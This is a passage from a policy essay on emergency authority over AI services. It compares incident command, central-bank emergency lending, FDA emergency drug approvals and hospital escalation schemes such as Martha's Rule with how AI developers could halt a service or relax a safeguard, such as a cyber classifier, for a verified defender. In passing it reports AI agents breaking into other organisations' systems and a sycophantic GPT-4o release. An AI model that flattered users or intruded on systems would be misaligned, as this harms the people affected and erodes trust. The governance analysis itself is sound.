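These disasters called for specialised federal teams, so they were probably harder to manage than the average fire. Even so, the conditions are plausible. Firefighters from neighbouring departments train together and know what a division supervisor does, unlike volunteers who formed a group the day before.

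*Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* gives a more favourable account. It judges that *unified command*, in which agencies with separate legal powers command jointly and each keeps its own authority, succeeded there in 2005. State and federal staff made joint decisions at every level. The paper gives four criteria for deciding who belongs in the joint command, including that members have authority and work in the same place. But it covers only one state in one disaster, and it leaves the roles of some senior federal officials unresolved.

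Some of the system's failures may come from later changes to it. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that officials simplified the original fire service version as they extended it to all hazards and all responders, and that this weakened important management functions. If so, an AI company that copies only the job titles would probably gain little.

This evidence is encouraging for ordinary AI faults but less so for unfamiliar ones. A developer's engineers know each other and deal with outages regularly. In the hypothetical case, they also have to work with hospital staff they have never met, an ambulance service and perhaps the police, on a kind of attack nobody has seen before. A unified command might help, but it would be better to know before an attack who at the hospital has authority to make decisions. Developers could at least practise with the customers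 whose services people's lives depend on.

### What an AI company's commander would need

Pilots and reactor operators get broad powers partly because others have checked that they can use them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a US reactor operator's licence expires after six years, and its holder must take part in drug and alcohol testing. Not all fire commanders hold such a licence, but public authorities have processes to qualify and certify them. AI has no comparable licence. An experienced engineer may know how to restart a service but have little idea why its biology safeguards block a particular question.

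A developer could set its own standard in the meantime. Commanders should know what each safeguard is for, which is Gilinsky's point about technical specifications, and they should rehearse shutting services down as well as bringing them back. A safety specialist should be on call with them. The developer should also have enough qualified people to cover nights and weekends, since OpenAI's trouble with the flattering version of GPT-4o became clear on a Sunday.

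The commander also needs explicit written authority, signed by the chief executive before any emergency, to restrict or stop any service, including the most profitable one, without asking first. The staff on duty need working controls, because the commander can't stop a service if the only person able to switch it off is absent.

One nervous engineer could cut off millions of customers and cost the company a fortune, and people could be hurt where ambulances or hospitals depend on the model. The delegation can reduce this risk by requiring the commander to use the narrowest measure that will work and to warn safety-critical customers if there is time. But requiring an executive's approval first would bring back the problems that the NRC wanted to avoid. The executive may be asleep or may not understand the fault, and the engineer may no longer feel responsible for the decision.

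The NRC's practice of passing the decision up to more senior staff is a poor model for halting an AI service, because senior staff at an AI company may know less about the incident than the commander does and be more concerned about revenue. An executive should still be able to replace a commander who is doing badly. The handover should be formal, with a stated reason and an announcement to everyone involved, so that it is clear who decided to keep the service running.

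A pilot shares the danger with the passengers, which gives the public some reason to trust the pilot's judgement. An AI company's commander usually works in an office and depends on the company for a salary. The employment contract should therefore protect the commander from punishment for any halt that was reasonable given the facts available at the time, even if the alarm was false. Someone outside the commander's chain of management should judge what was reasonable. Even then, it would be hard to prove that a missed promotion two years later was connected to the halt. Customer contracts should also allow emergency suspensions, so that the commander doesn't have to weigh the risk of a lawsuit during an emergency.

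Loosening a safeguard calls for a stricter test, and 50.54(x) provides a good one. Before lifting the classifier for the hospital's security staff, the commander should ask whether anything within the existing rules would protect patients adequately. The developer's own security team might already be approved to use the model without the classifier. If so, the hospital could send that team the intruders' commands to analyse, and the commander wouldn't need to lift the classifier for an account that the intruders may control. If there were no such team, the commander could consider a brief exemption for that one account, but only after someone had confirmed the requester's identity by phone and a second qualified person had agreed.

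## When should an emergency authority relax a rule? Central banks and emergency drug approval

Lifting the classifier for the hospital's account would be a little like making an emergency loan. Somebody in trouble asks for an exception to the ordinary rules, nobody has time to check the story properly, and some of the people who ask shouldn't get one. Central banks have dealt with such requests since at least the nineteenth century. They act as *lender of last resort* when they lend to banks that urgently need cash and can't borrow it elsewhere. Drug regulators face a similar choice in an epidemic, when doctors want medicines before testing is finished.

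### How a sound bank can fail in a week

Suppose a bank holds $10 million in cash and $100 million in loans that its customers will repay over several years. It owes its depositors $100 million, so it is *solvent*, meaning it owns more than it owes. Then a false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors ask for $40 million by Friday. The bank's cash covers the first $10 million. To raise the rest, it has to sell loans in a hurry, and buyers offer only 60 cents on the dollar, so it sells $50 million of loans for $30 million. It then holds $50 million in loans but still owes depositors $60 million, so the withdrawals have made it insolvent.

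If the central bank had lent it the $30 million, the bank would have kept all its loans. It would have owed $90 million against assets of $100 million, and the remaining depositors would have had no reason to leave.

A central bank may have only hours to decide whether to relax a rule. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023 (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024, *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*). In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days.

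### Bagehot's rule

In the London panic of 1825, the Bank of England first tried to protect its reserve by lending as little as possible. Credit almost disappeared. The Bank then lent in ways it had never tried before, which ended the panic. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot drew on this and later panics for advice that central bankers still quote: lend freely, on good collateral, at a high rate of interest.

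*Collateral* is property that the lender can keep if the borrower doesn't repay. Requiring it protects the central bank from loss and screens out most borrowers who are really bankrupt, because they have little of value left to pledge. Bagehot wanted the Bank to accept any collateral that counted as good in ordinary times, since even sound assets are hard to sell in a panic.

Bagehot called the high interest rate "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity". Banks that are merely nervous, or that could borrow from another bank, won't pay it, but a bank that would otherwise fail within days will. The rate also gives borrowers a reason to repay as soon as they can borrow normally again.

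Bagehot wanted the Bank to lend freely because he thought that if it turned away one merchant with good security, the whole market would hear of it within half an hour and become more frightened. He also wanted the Bank to announce its policy beforehand, since people who trust that they can get cash later have less reason to demand it now.

Bagehot was partly describing existing practice. In *Bagehot for beginners*, Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini found that the Bank of England had gradually moved to lending freely against good collateral after 1847. They also found that its exposure to defaults fell as its emergency role grew, which suggests that a lender can help more borrowers without taking more risk if it screens them well.

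### Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, ordinarily lends to banks through a standing facility called the *discount window*. The law limits who may borrow, against what collateral and for how long. Congress added an emergency power, section 13(3), in July 1932. According to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, thousands of banks had failed, and Fed officials worried that creditworthy businesses couldn't get loans.

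The Fed may use the power only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", which the law doesn't define. At least five members of the Fed's seven-seat board must vote in favour. If five can't be reached, the U.S. Code allows the available members to act, provided there are at least two and they all agree. The Fed also needs evidence that the borrowers can't get adequate credit elsewhere, much as a reactor operator may depart from the licence only if no adequate alternative is apparent.

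The Fed used section 13(3) to make 123 small loans to businesses in the 1930s, then did not use it to lend to firms other than banks again until 2008. That year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* report, it opened lending programmes for whole markets and also helped particular companies. It lent $29 billion to help JP Morgan Chase take over the investment bank Bear Stearns and offered the insurer AIG an $85 billion credit line. Emergency credit peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. Borrowers repaid all of it with interest, and the Fed made more than $30 billion.

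The financial result was good, but the episode also showed how little the law restrained the Fed. The section allowed only loans, so when the Fed wanted to take over troubled assets, it set up companies and lent them the money to buy the assets. It had to judge quickly whether AIG and the others were solvent while their assets were losing value. It refused to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers for lack of good collateral, although some of the collateral it accepted from others had also raised doubts.

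In 2010 Congress tried to stop such rescues without taking away the Fed's power to calm a market. The amended section, which the Federal Reserve publishes, requires a programme to have "broad-based eligibility", so the Fed can't design one to save a single company. Insolvent firms may not borrow, and the Fed can ask a borrower's chief executive to certify that the firm is solvent. The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance. The Fed has to send Congress its reasons, the borrowers' names and the terms within seven days, and update the figures every 30 days.

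The Fed's own 2015 rule added that at least five borrowers must be eligible, the interest rate must be higher than the market rate in normal times, and borrowers must have kept up with their debts for the previous 90 days. New lending ends after a year unless five board members and the Treasury Secretary extend it. Some members of Congress still thought the Fed had too much freedom. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, replied that the further limits they proposed would "essentially repeal" its remaining ability to act in a crisis.

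The Fed used the amended power in March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted lending to companies and local governments. Markets recovered quickly, and borrowers took much less than the Fed had offered, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). The programmes may still have worked, since Bagehot would have expected the offer alone to calm people. Some programmes closed at the end of 2020 and most of the others in March 2021. Congress barred the Fed from reopening several of them.

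### A programme built over a weekend

The next use came after regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, 10 March 2023. By Monday morning the Fed was running a new scheme, the Bank Term Funding Program. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025) attributes the speed to the discount window's existing systems. Banks that had already completed the paperwork and lodged suitable bonds there could join by phone.

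The terms were much softer than Bagehot's. Banks' bonds had lost value because interest rates had risen, yet the Fed lent against their full face value. The loans ran for up to a year at a fixed rate, only a tenth of a percentage point above the rate markets expected over that period. By late 2023 markets expected rate cuts, and the cost of a loan fell below the interest the Fed paid banks on their deposits, so a bank could profit by borrowing from the Fed and leaving the money there. Weekly lending averaged $14 billion over the life of the programme but reached $78 billion in the week of 15 January 2024. The Fed raised the minimum rate that month and stopped making new loans in March.

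Arseneau and colleagues, who work at the Fed, conclude that the programme helped to avert a wider banking crisis, but they can't separate its effect from that of the government's guarantee of all deposits at two failed banks, announced the same day. Banks repaid every loan. Even so, a modest change in market conditions was enough to make borrowing under the emergency exception a bargain, and the Fed took several weeks to correct the price.

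One stricter condition was that banks could pledge only bonds they had owned before 12 March 2023, so nobody could buy cheap bonds after the announcement and borrow against their face value.

### Moral hazard and stigma

People who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid trouble. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and it is hard to measure because banks that use an emergency programme may differ from other banks in many ways. *Emergency Lending and Moral Hazard* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2025) estimates how access to the 2023 programme affected banks' later behaviour. Some banks happened to have lodged the right kind of bonds at the discount window before the crisis, which made the programme easier for them to join. Those banks were otherwise much like the rest, so the paper could estimate the effect of access by comparing the two groups.

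Regulators had told all banks to find more varied sources of funding and to practise borrowing from the discount window. Banks with more access to the programme did less of both. They were also more likely to sell bonds at a loss, which the programme was supposed to make unnecessary. The same pattern appeared at the end of 2024, when hardly any of the loans remained. The effect disappeared in a test that repeated the analysis with collateral the programme didn't accept.

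The result is fairly convincing, though it doesn't show that the Fed should have let the run continue. Kandrac and Schlusche accept that the benefits of preventing a panic can easily outweigh the drawbacks. They would rather have permanent facilities that banks prepare to use than a new scheme for each crisis.

Some borrowers have the opposite problem and avoid help they need. A bank that borrows from the central bank may look weak, and depositors who find out may leave. This problem is called *stigma*. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) measured it using banks' bids in a temporary auction of Fed loans. The Fed's discount window offered the same banks equal or better terms at a posted rate, so they had no financial reason to bid above that rate, but more than half of the bidders did. On average, banks were willing to pay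 about 0.44 percentage points extra to avoid the window, and 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers failed.

The Fed had designed the auction to be less embarrassing than borrowing from the discount window. Banks bid at the same time and received the money three days later, so taking part didn't suggest that a bank was desperate. Banks borrowed heavily at the auctions after largely ignoring the window.

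The stigma of borrowing from the Fed outlasted that crisis. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar found that in the year after May 2023, small American banks paid nearly $500 million more in interest to borrow from other banks than the discount window would have charged. Banks that paid these higher rates were more than three times as likely to fail, while those that used the window were less likely to fail than a typical bank. Borrowing from the Fed was a poor sign of weakness, but banks still feared that others would take it as one. Since 2010 the Fed has had to publish borrowers' names after a delay, which helps the public hold it to account but probably gives banks another reason to stay away.

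### Eleven weeks of hydroxychloroquine

Companies normally have to prove that a drug works before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In a declared emergency, the agency can issue an *emergency use authorization* on weaker evidence. It must reasonably believe, among other things, that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

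On 28 March 2020 a federal agency that develops and buys emergency medicines asked the FDA to authorise hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs, for COVID-19. The FDA did so the same day. It relied on laboratory studies, a brief report on 100 patients in China that didn't specify the comparison group, and a non-randomised French study of 20 patients. Doctors had long experience of the drugs' side effects, and many were already giving them to COVID-19 patients.

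The authorization was narrow. It covered drugs from the national stockpile for hospitalised adults and teenagers who weighed at least 50 kilograms, and only if they couldn't join a clinical trial. Hospital staff could watch for side effects, and sending patients to trials first meant researchers could still find out whether the drugs worked.

The FDA (2020) ended the authorization on 15 June. In its letter and memorandum, it cited a large randomised trial in which hydroxychloroquine reduced neither deaths nor time in hospital. Its pharmacologists had also rechecked the laboratory studies and concluded that the recommended doses were probably too low to act against the virus. Doses couldn't safely be much higher, and reports of heart problems were still coming in. The FDA let patients who had already started the drugs finish them if their doctors thought it necessary.

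The agency was able to correct its mistake in 79 days, which is quick for a regulator, because the trials had continued. The decision in March is harder to defend. President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs, and Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reported harsh criticism that the authorization had put politics ahead of science. The agency that made the request and the agency that approved it belonged to the same government department. A second approval is a weaker check when both approvers answer to the same person. At an AI company, that person could be a chief executive who wants to please an important customer.

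### Emergency access to a restricted model

AI developers already withhold some hacking capabilities from most customers. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model widely, it reserved the full cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI also released a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a small number of approved customers.

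Defenders can apply for access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which has two tiers, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In September 2026 OpenAI offered access to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents the year before. The offer is closer to the discount window than to section 13(3), because OpenAI arranged it with a known partner through an existing programme. The harder case is a defender who never applied and is under attack now, like the hypothetical hospital.

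The closest equivalent to collateral is control that the requester gives the developer beforehand. A hospital could register two named security staff, a phone number and the systems it is entitled to defend. During an emergency, it could agree to use the model only in a workspace run by the developer, whose staff can read every request and stop the session. An impostor would struggle to provide the registration details and wouldn't want to be monitored. Like the bonds in 2023, the registration should count only if it predates the emergency.

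Charging extra for emergency access would be a poor penalty rate, because criminals can pay with stolen cards, while a small hospital may have no budget for it. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* does the opposite, setting aside $1 billion for subsidised access, training and other support. The penalty could instead be inconvenience. The hospital might have to accept full logging, keep a member of staff on the phone throughout and write a report afterwards. A defender in the middle of an attack would put up with that for an afternoon, but a company that only wanted fewer refusals would probably go through the normal application process.

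A hospital shouldn't have to accept publicity in exchange for an emergency exception. If it expects to be named in the news, it may hide the attack or turn to a model with no safeguards, much as stigma can keep banks from seeking emergency loans from a central bank. The developer could give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only totals.

In a solvency test, a lender checks whether the borrower is sound apart from the emergency. Before granting access to a model, a developer similarly needs to know whether the requester still controls its own accounts and computers. An honest hospital can fail this test if intruders have its passwords, and its staff would then have to work from clean machines. The developer could also check the customer's record, as the Fed does with its 90-day rule, and refuse an account with recent violations.

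The developer should also adopt a modified form of broad eligibility. It should write its conditions for a class of organisations, such as all hospitals, so that its biggest customer can't get special treatment by phoning an executive. But it should grant exemptions one account at a time.

Emergency exceptions would probably create moral hazard. If hospitals could count on emergency access, fewer would register in advance, and a developer that could always grant exceptions would have less reason to fix a classifier that blocks honest defenders. Requiring registration for emergency help would address the first problem. A yearly test call would show whether the phone numbers still work, much like the practice loans that regulators want banks to take out.

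### A loan can be repaid

Borrowers repaid the Fed in full after 2008 and again after 2023. If one had defaulted, the Fed could have sold the collateral. A developer can't take back attack code, and no deposit would compensate the other hospitals if criminals used the code against them. Emergency drugs are a closer comparison, since nobody can take back a dose either. But the main risk of a drug falls on the patient who takes it, while attack code can harm people who had no part in the decision.

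The advice to lend freely doesn't carry over to AI. A central bank lends widely because each refusal frightens other depositors, and a well-known promise to lend can stop a run before it starts. Giving a hospital's staff a better model won't by itself drive intruders out of its network, and a public promise of easy access would attract impostors. The developer should act quickly for those who qualify but limit what it gives them.

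How much to allow depends on what the intruders would gain if the request came from them. Explaining commands they have already used would tell them little they don't know, so the engineer could allow that after a phone check. Searching the records software for undiscovered flaws is riskier, because every hospital with the same software would be exposed until the manufacturer fixed them. The developer could run that search itself and send the results to the manufacturer. Writing a new working attack is rarely necessary to protect a hospital, and an emergency is a bad time to start allowing it. Access can also be limited to some users, as it was when Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned on 26 June 2026.

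The case for loosening the rules is much weaker for dangerous biology than for software attacks, because nobody can issue a repair for the human body. A manufacturer can repair software in days or weeks, after which the attack code loses most of its value.

A refusal may also achieve little. Hugging Face's responders switched to an open-weight model, which an attacker could have downloaded too. If a capability is already freely available, the safeguard mostly hinders defenders who follow the rules, and lifting it for a verified defender does little harm. The developer should save its strictest refusals for capabilities the requester couldn't get elsewhere.

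## Who should be able to raise the alarm? Escalation in hospitals

Emergency authority is no use until somebody notices a problem and tells the person who can act on it. Hospitals have plenty of experience with this going wrong. When a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse, a nurse or relative often notices before the doctor in charge, who may be busy, asleep or unconvinced.

### Adding up the vital signs

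An *early warning score* combines routine measurements into one number that shows how ill a patient is. Many British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2. A nurse takes six measurements and notes whether the patient is breathing extra oxygen. The chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives each item up to 3 points, with more points the further it is from normal.

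Here are the readings of an invented patient who has an infection after an operation:

| Measurement | 2 p.m. | Points | 6 p.m. | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 20 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen in the blood | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 112 | 0 | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse | 95 | 1 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
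| Temperature | 38.2°C | 1 | 38.5°C | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | | 7 |

Together, the six o'clock readings put the patient in the highest risk group, although none is very alarming alone and a tired nurse could explain away each of them.

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out the response to each score. At 1 to 4, staff repeat the measurements at least every four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether to do more. At 5 or above, staff measure at least hourly, and the nurse must immediately inform the patient's doctors and request an urgent assessment. The College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) adds that at 7 or above, the responders must include staff with critical care skills, such as keeping an airway open. A single reading that scores 3 also requires an urgent review on the ward, even if the total is low.

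This makes a nurse's phone call at night much easier. "The score is seven" is harder to dismiss than "I don't like the look of him", and both people on the call know what should happen next. But the score covers only what the nurse measures, and only at the time of measurement. Nobody would have had to check the invented patient again until eight o'clock.

### Calling for help without permission

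Traditionally, a worried nurse told a junior doctor, who might ask a more senior one, and so on up to the consultant in charge. Anyone in that chain who was busy or disagreed could delay treatment. Many hospitals now have a *rapid response team*, also called a medical emergency team, whose members are trained to treat critically ill patients and will come to any ward. A nurse can usually call the team without the treating doctor's consent. The calling criteria often include serious worry about the patient, so a nurse doesn't need an abnormal reading to call.

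The nurse gains a right to summon help but no new right to decide on treatment. *Successful implementation of a medical emergency team* (Tridente, Elmore and colleagues, 2015) describes an English hospital where the emergency team assesses the patient, moves them somewhere safer if necessary, and prescribes a plan that the patient's own doctors and nurses follow. A nurse who calls the team is only asking someone qualified to assess the patient, not overriding a rule as a doctor does when opening a restricted patient record in an emergency.

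Hospitals can give so many people the right to call the team because an unnecessary call takes up perhaps half an hour of the team's time, whereas an unnecessary drug or operation can kill the patient.

### The MERIT trial

The largest experiment on these teams had disappointing results. The MERIT trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce a medical emergency team or to keep their existing cardiac arrest teams. The control hospitals didn't publicise the study. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* gives the schedule as two months of measurement, four months of training, and six months with the teams in operation. The researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

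Hospitals with the new teams had 5.31 of these events per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.86 in the control hospitals. A difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

The trial also showed that staff often didn't call. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went into intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. MERIT therefore tested what happens when hospitals give staff the right to summon help and most don't use it in time. It is weaker evidence of what the teams can do once they arrive.

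Later research is more favourable. In *Rapid Response Systems* (2015), Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon pooled 29 studies and found that the teams were associated with 13% lower hospital mortality among adults and about a third fewer cardiac arrests. In *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* (2012), Tobin and Santamaria used state records from hospitals across Melbourne and found lower mortality after the teams had been running for two years, far longer than MERIT's six months.

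The disagreement has two main explanations, both probably partly right. One is that most of the favourable studies compare hospitals before and after they introduced a team, and hospitals tend to improve over time. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell from the first period to the last across the two groups combined, so researchers using a simple before-and-after comparison could have credited the teams with some improvement that would have happened without them.

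The other explanation is that MERIT's hospitals hardly used their teams. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reported fewer deaths at one hospital, where the team received 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, compared with 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in MERIT. That hospital had spent 12 months preparing its staff, compared with four months in MERIT. According to the paper, MERIT also had too few hospitals, with too much variation between them, to detect a modest benefit.

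The responders may not always need to come from outside the patient's usual team. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* cites research in which a response system built around the patient's usual doctors and nurses was also associated with lower mortality, although that team included some extra trained staff. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from a firm duty to respond quickly.

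### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. She developed sepsis in hospital. Her family told staff that she was getting worse, but staff didn't respond, and she died in 2021. A coroner ruled in 2023 that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier.

English hospitals began to introduce Martha's Rule in May 2024. According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, staff must ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, relatives and carers who have spoken to the ward team and still feel ignored can phone a dedicated number to request a rapid review by a different team. Staff can do the same if their own colleagues aren't listening. NHS trusts have to put all of this in place on their inpatient wards by 31 March 2027.

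NHS England's *Martha's Rule* core standards require that a clinician who isn't directly responsible for the patient's care does the review, and that someone tells the caller the outcome. The standards call for a prompt review but set no time limit, which is surprising because NEWS2 specifies exactly how often staff should check a patient's pulse.

Patients, families and staff had made more than 19,000 calls under Martha's Rule by July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The NHS plans to extend the scheme to every accident and emergency department by March 2028. A pilot in seven trusts led to 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff.

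NHS England's fuller figures cover 16,160 calls up to May 2026, of which 4,986 concerned a patient who was rapidly getting worse. These calls led to 2,965 changes in treatment, including 664 transfers to intensive care, specialists or other more advanced care. Many of the remaining calls were useful too, since 4,208 dealt with clinical problems such as late medication or delayed tests.

It is harder to say how many lives the calls have saved. NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) described 524 transfers as potentially life-saving, but it had no comparison group, and some ward teams would have noticed the problem an hour later without a call. A three-year national study of how hospitals use the scheme began in July.

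In 82% of the recent calls about deterioration, the patient's early warning score would not have triggered a review. That isn't the share of all deteriorating patients the score misses, because when the score works, staff usually respond and nobody needs to call. More than two-thirds of the low-scoring patients still needed a transfer or another change in treatment, so the relatives and nurses who called about them were usually right to be concerned.

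By contrast, NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 439 cases in which someone called even though the score recorded beforehand was already high enough to trigger a review. Some of those callers may have been quicker than the ward team, but the pattern looks a lot like MERIT, where patients met the criteria and nobody came.

### Why alarms go unanswered or unspoken

Staff who hear too many needless alarms stop reacting to them, which hospitals call *alarm fatigue*. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). On the ordinary ward, about 99% of the alarms from patients' monitors required no action. The more of these needless alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the more slowly the nurse responded to the next alarm. The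 study was small and couldn't prove that the earlier alarms caused the delay, but that explanation is plausible.

Human callers can overload a service too. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a hospital that had run a similar phone line for years. It received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real worries about a patient. As Martha's Rule became better known, more people phoned about waiting times and other complaints. The nurse sensibly wants the NHS to give those callers somewhere else to go, though the account is one person's experience.

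Fear of senior staff keeps other alarms from being raised at all. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Hofling and colleagues, *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966). A man whom the nurses had never met phoned 22 of them on their wards, said he was a doctor, and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the box. Hospital policy forbade orders by phone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug before a researcher stopped them. (The pills were harmless.)

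The experiment measured obedience, which isn't quite the same as fear, and nurses have more standing now than in 1966. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977, with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues they could consult, 16 of 18 didn't follow the order. Knowledge and a second opinion apparently help a lot. But a nurse who can't refuse a stranger on the phone will probably also hesitate to call a team that the consultant doesn't want on the ward.

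A formal right to call won't remove that hesitation by itself. Wired-Gov's *Implementing Martha's Rule*, a reflection by someone who helped introduce the scheme, reports that staff felt less able to use complicated procedures and that confidence to speak up mattered more than the procedure. Hospitals also have to reach people who don't know the right exists. People with higher education were four times more likely to have heard of Martha's Rule, according to Newswav's *The 'life-saving' impact Martha's Rule is having in NHS hospitals*.

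### Who should be able to report an AI anomaly?

Almost anyone should be able to trigger a review of an AI model, because the first person to see a fault might be a junior engineer, a customer's employee, an outside researcher or an ordinary user. These people need a way to reach someone who can shut down the service, but they don't need that power themselves. Very few people should be able to decide what happens once a review is triggered.

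In the March figures for Martha's Rule, families made 2,814 of the 4,336 calls about a patient who was rapidly getting worse, while staff made only 1,153. Staff calls were more likely to be about such a patient (60%, compared with 29% of calls from families and 20% from patients), but families called much more often. A hospital that stopped taking calls from families because most were about something else would lose most of its calls about deteriorating patients.

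Customers are a little like patients' families in that they know what normal looks like. An ambulance dispatcher who uses a model every day might notice that its routes have been strange since Tuesday, while the developer's dashboards still show a healthy service. The developer should accept the dispatcher's report even if the dispatcher can't say what is causing the problem, just as a rapid response team accepts a call from a nurse who can't yet explain her worry. OpenAI's expert testers had that kind of worry about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a rule letting any of them require an independent review before release might have stopped it.

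An AI developer with a similar system would receive far more reports than hospitals do. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month and received 1,180 calls under Martha's Rule in March 2026, or roughly one for every 1,270 admissions. At the same rate, a developer whose chatbot has 100 million monthly users would receive nearly 80,000 reports a month, many of them complaints about refusals or bills. Nobody could carefully review each one within an hour.

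So the developer needs separate lines for reports. Its own staff, safety-critical customers and researchers with a record of good reports should be able to reach a person directly. Reports from the general public could go through software that groups similar ones, since fifty reports of the same odd behaviour in one evening are more informative than one. Complaints about bills need their own address. Otherwise the people who read the urgent reports will end up like the nurses on that children's ward, or the staff at Knight Capital who didn't read 97 emails.

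Each group also has its own reasons to keep quiet. Employees may worry about annoying a manager whose product is about to launch. They should be able to go past that manager to a reviewer who doesn't work on the product, and the company should treat mistaken reports made in good faith as part of the job. Researchers who test a model's safeguards may be breaking the terms of use, and could lose their accounts or be sued for reporting the results. Developers should promise in advance not to punish careful research of this kind. Most users have nothing to fear but don't know where to report a problem, or assume that nobody will read their report, so the product should include a link for reporting problems and the developer should reply.

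### After the report

MERIT is a warning against stopping there, because a right to summon help does little if nobody uses it or nobody comes. Every urgent report should start a clock, with a named person responsible for each deadline. The right intervals depend on how fast the harm can spread. For the hypothetical attack on the hospital, something like this seems reasonable:

1. The hospital phones at 2:30. By 2:45, someone on duty has read the report, checked it against the monitoring data and passed it to the incident commander.
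2. By 3:00 the commander has either restricted something or written down why not. "We are still investigating" doesn't count as a reason unless it comes with a new deadline.
3. If the commander has done neither, the report goes automatically to a safety specialist outside the product team, who can order a narrow restriction, such as slowing new accounts.
4. By the end of the day, the developer has told the hospital what it decided and how to ask for another review.

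The third step matters most because it sends an unanswered report to someone else. In the ordinary chain, a report can sit in a busy person's inbox without anyone technically refusing it.

A missed deadline could also restrict the model automatically. OpenAI's 30-minute default for its internal tests is close to such a rule. A similar rule could work for reports from employees and registered customers, whose identity the developer can check, if the restriction is small and easy to undo. It would be a mistake for anonymous reports, because an attacker could file a hundred of them and wait for the deadlines to pass. A missed deadline should never loosen a safeguard. If nobody answers the hospital's request to lift the classifier, the request should move to another qualified person, and the classifier should stay on until that person decides.

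A quick review needn't end in action. Up to March 2026, 42% of reviews of deteriorating patients under Martha's Rule ended with advice and no change in treatment. If an AI developer's urgent reviews always led to a restriction, its threshold for reporting would probably be too high.

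## Who can stop or relax an AI deployment inside companies today?

An urgent report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. At an AI developer, the power to act comes mainly from the company's frontier safety framework, which sets out who approves a release and who can refuse one. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

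In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and kept OpenAI and Google DeepMind near the top. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the grades cover safety in general, so a company could do well without having decided who may switch off a model outside working hours.

Anthropic and OpenAI are useful to compare here because both have published their decision procedures in some detail, and both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems (Fortune, 2026).

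### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain why it considers the risks of its models justified. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and make the final decision on any release that depends on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

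Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If both must approve a release, the officer can block one that the chief executive wants, which is a real check. But if both must also approve a halt, either of them could keep a dangerous model running.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates has the final say on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and can accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse the leadership's decision.

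| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
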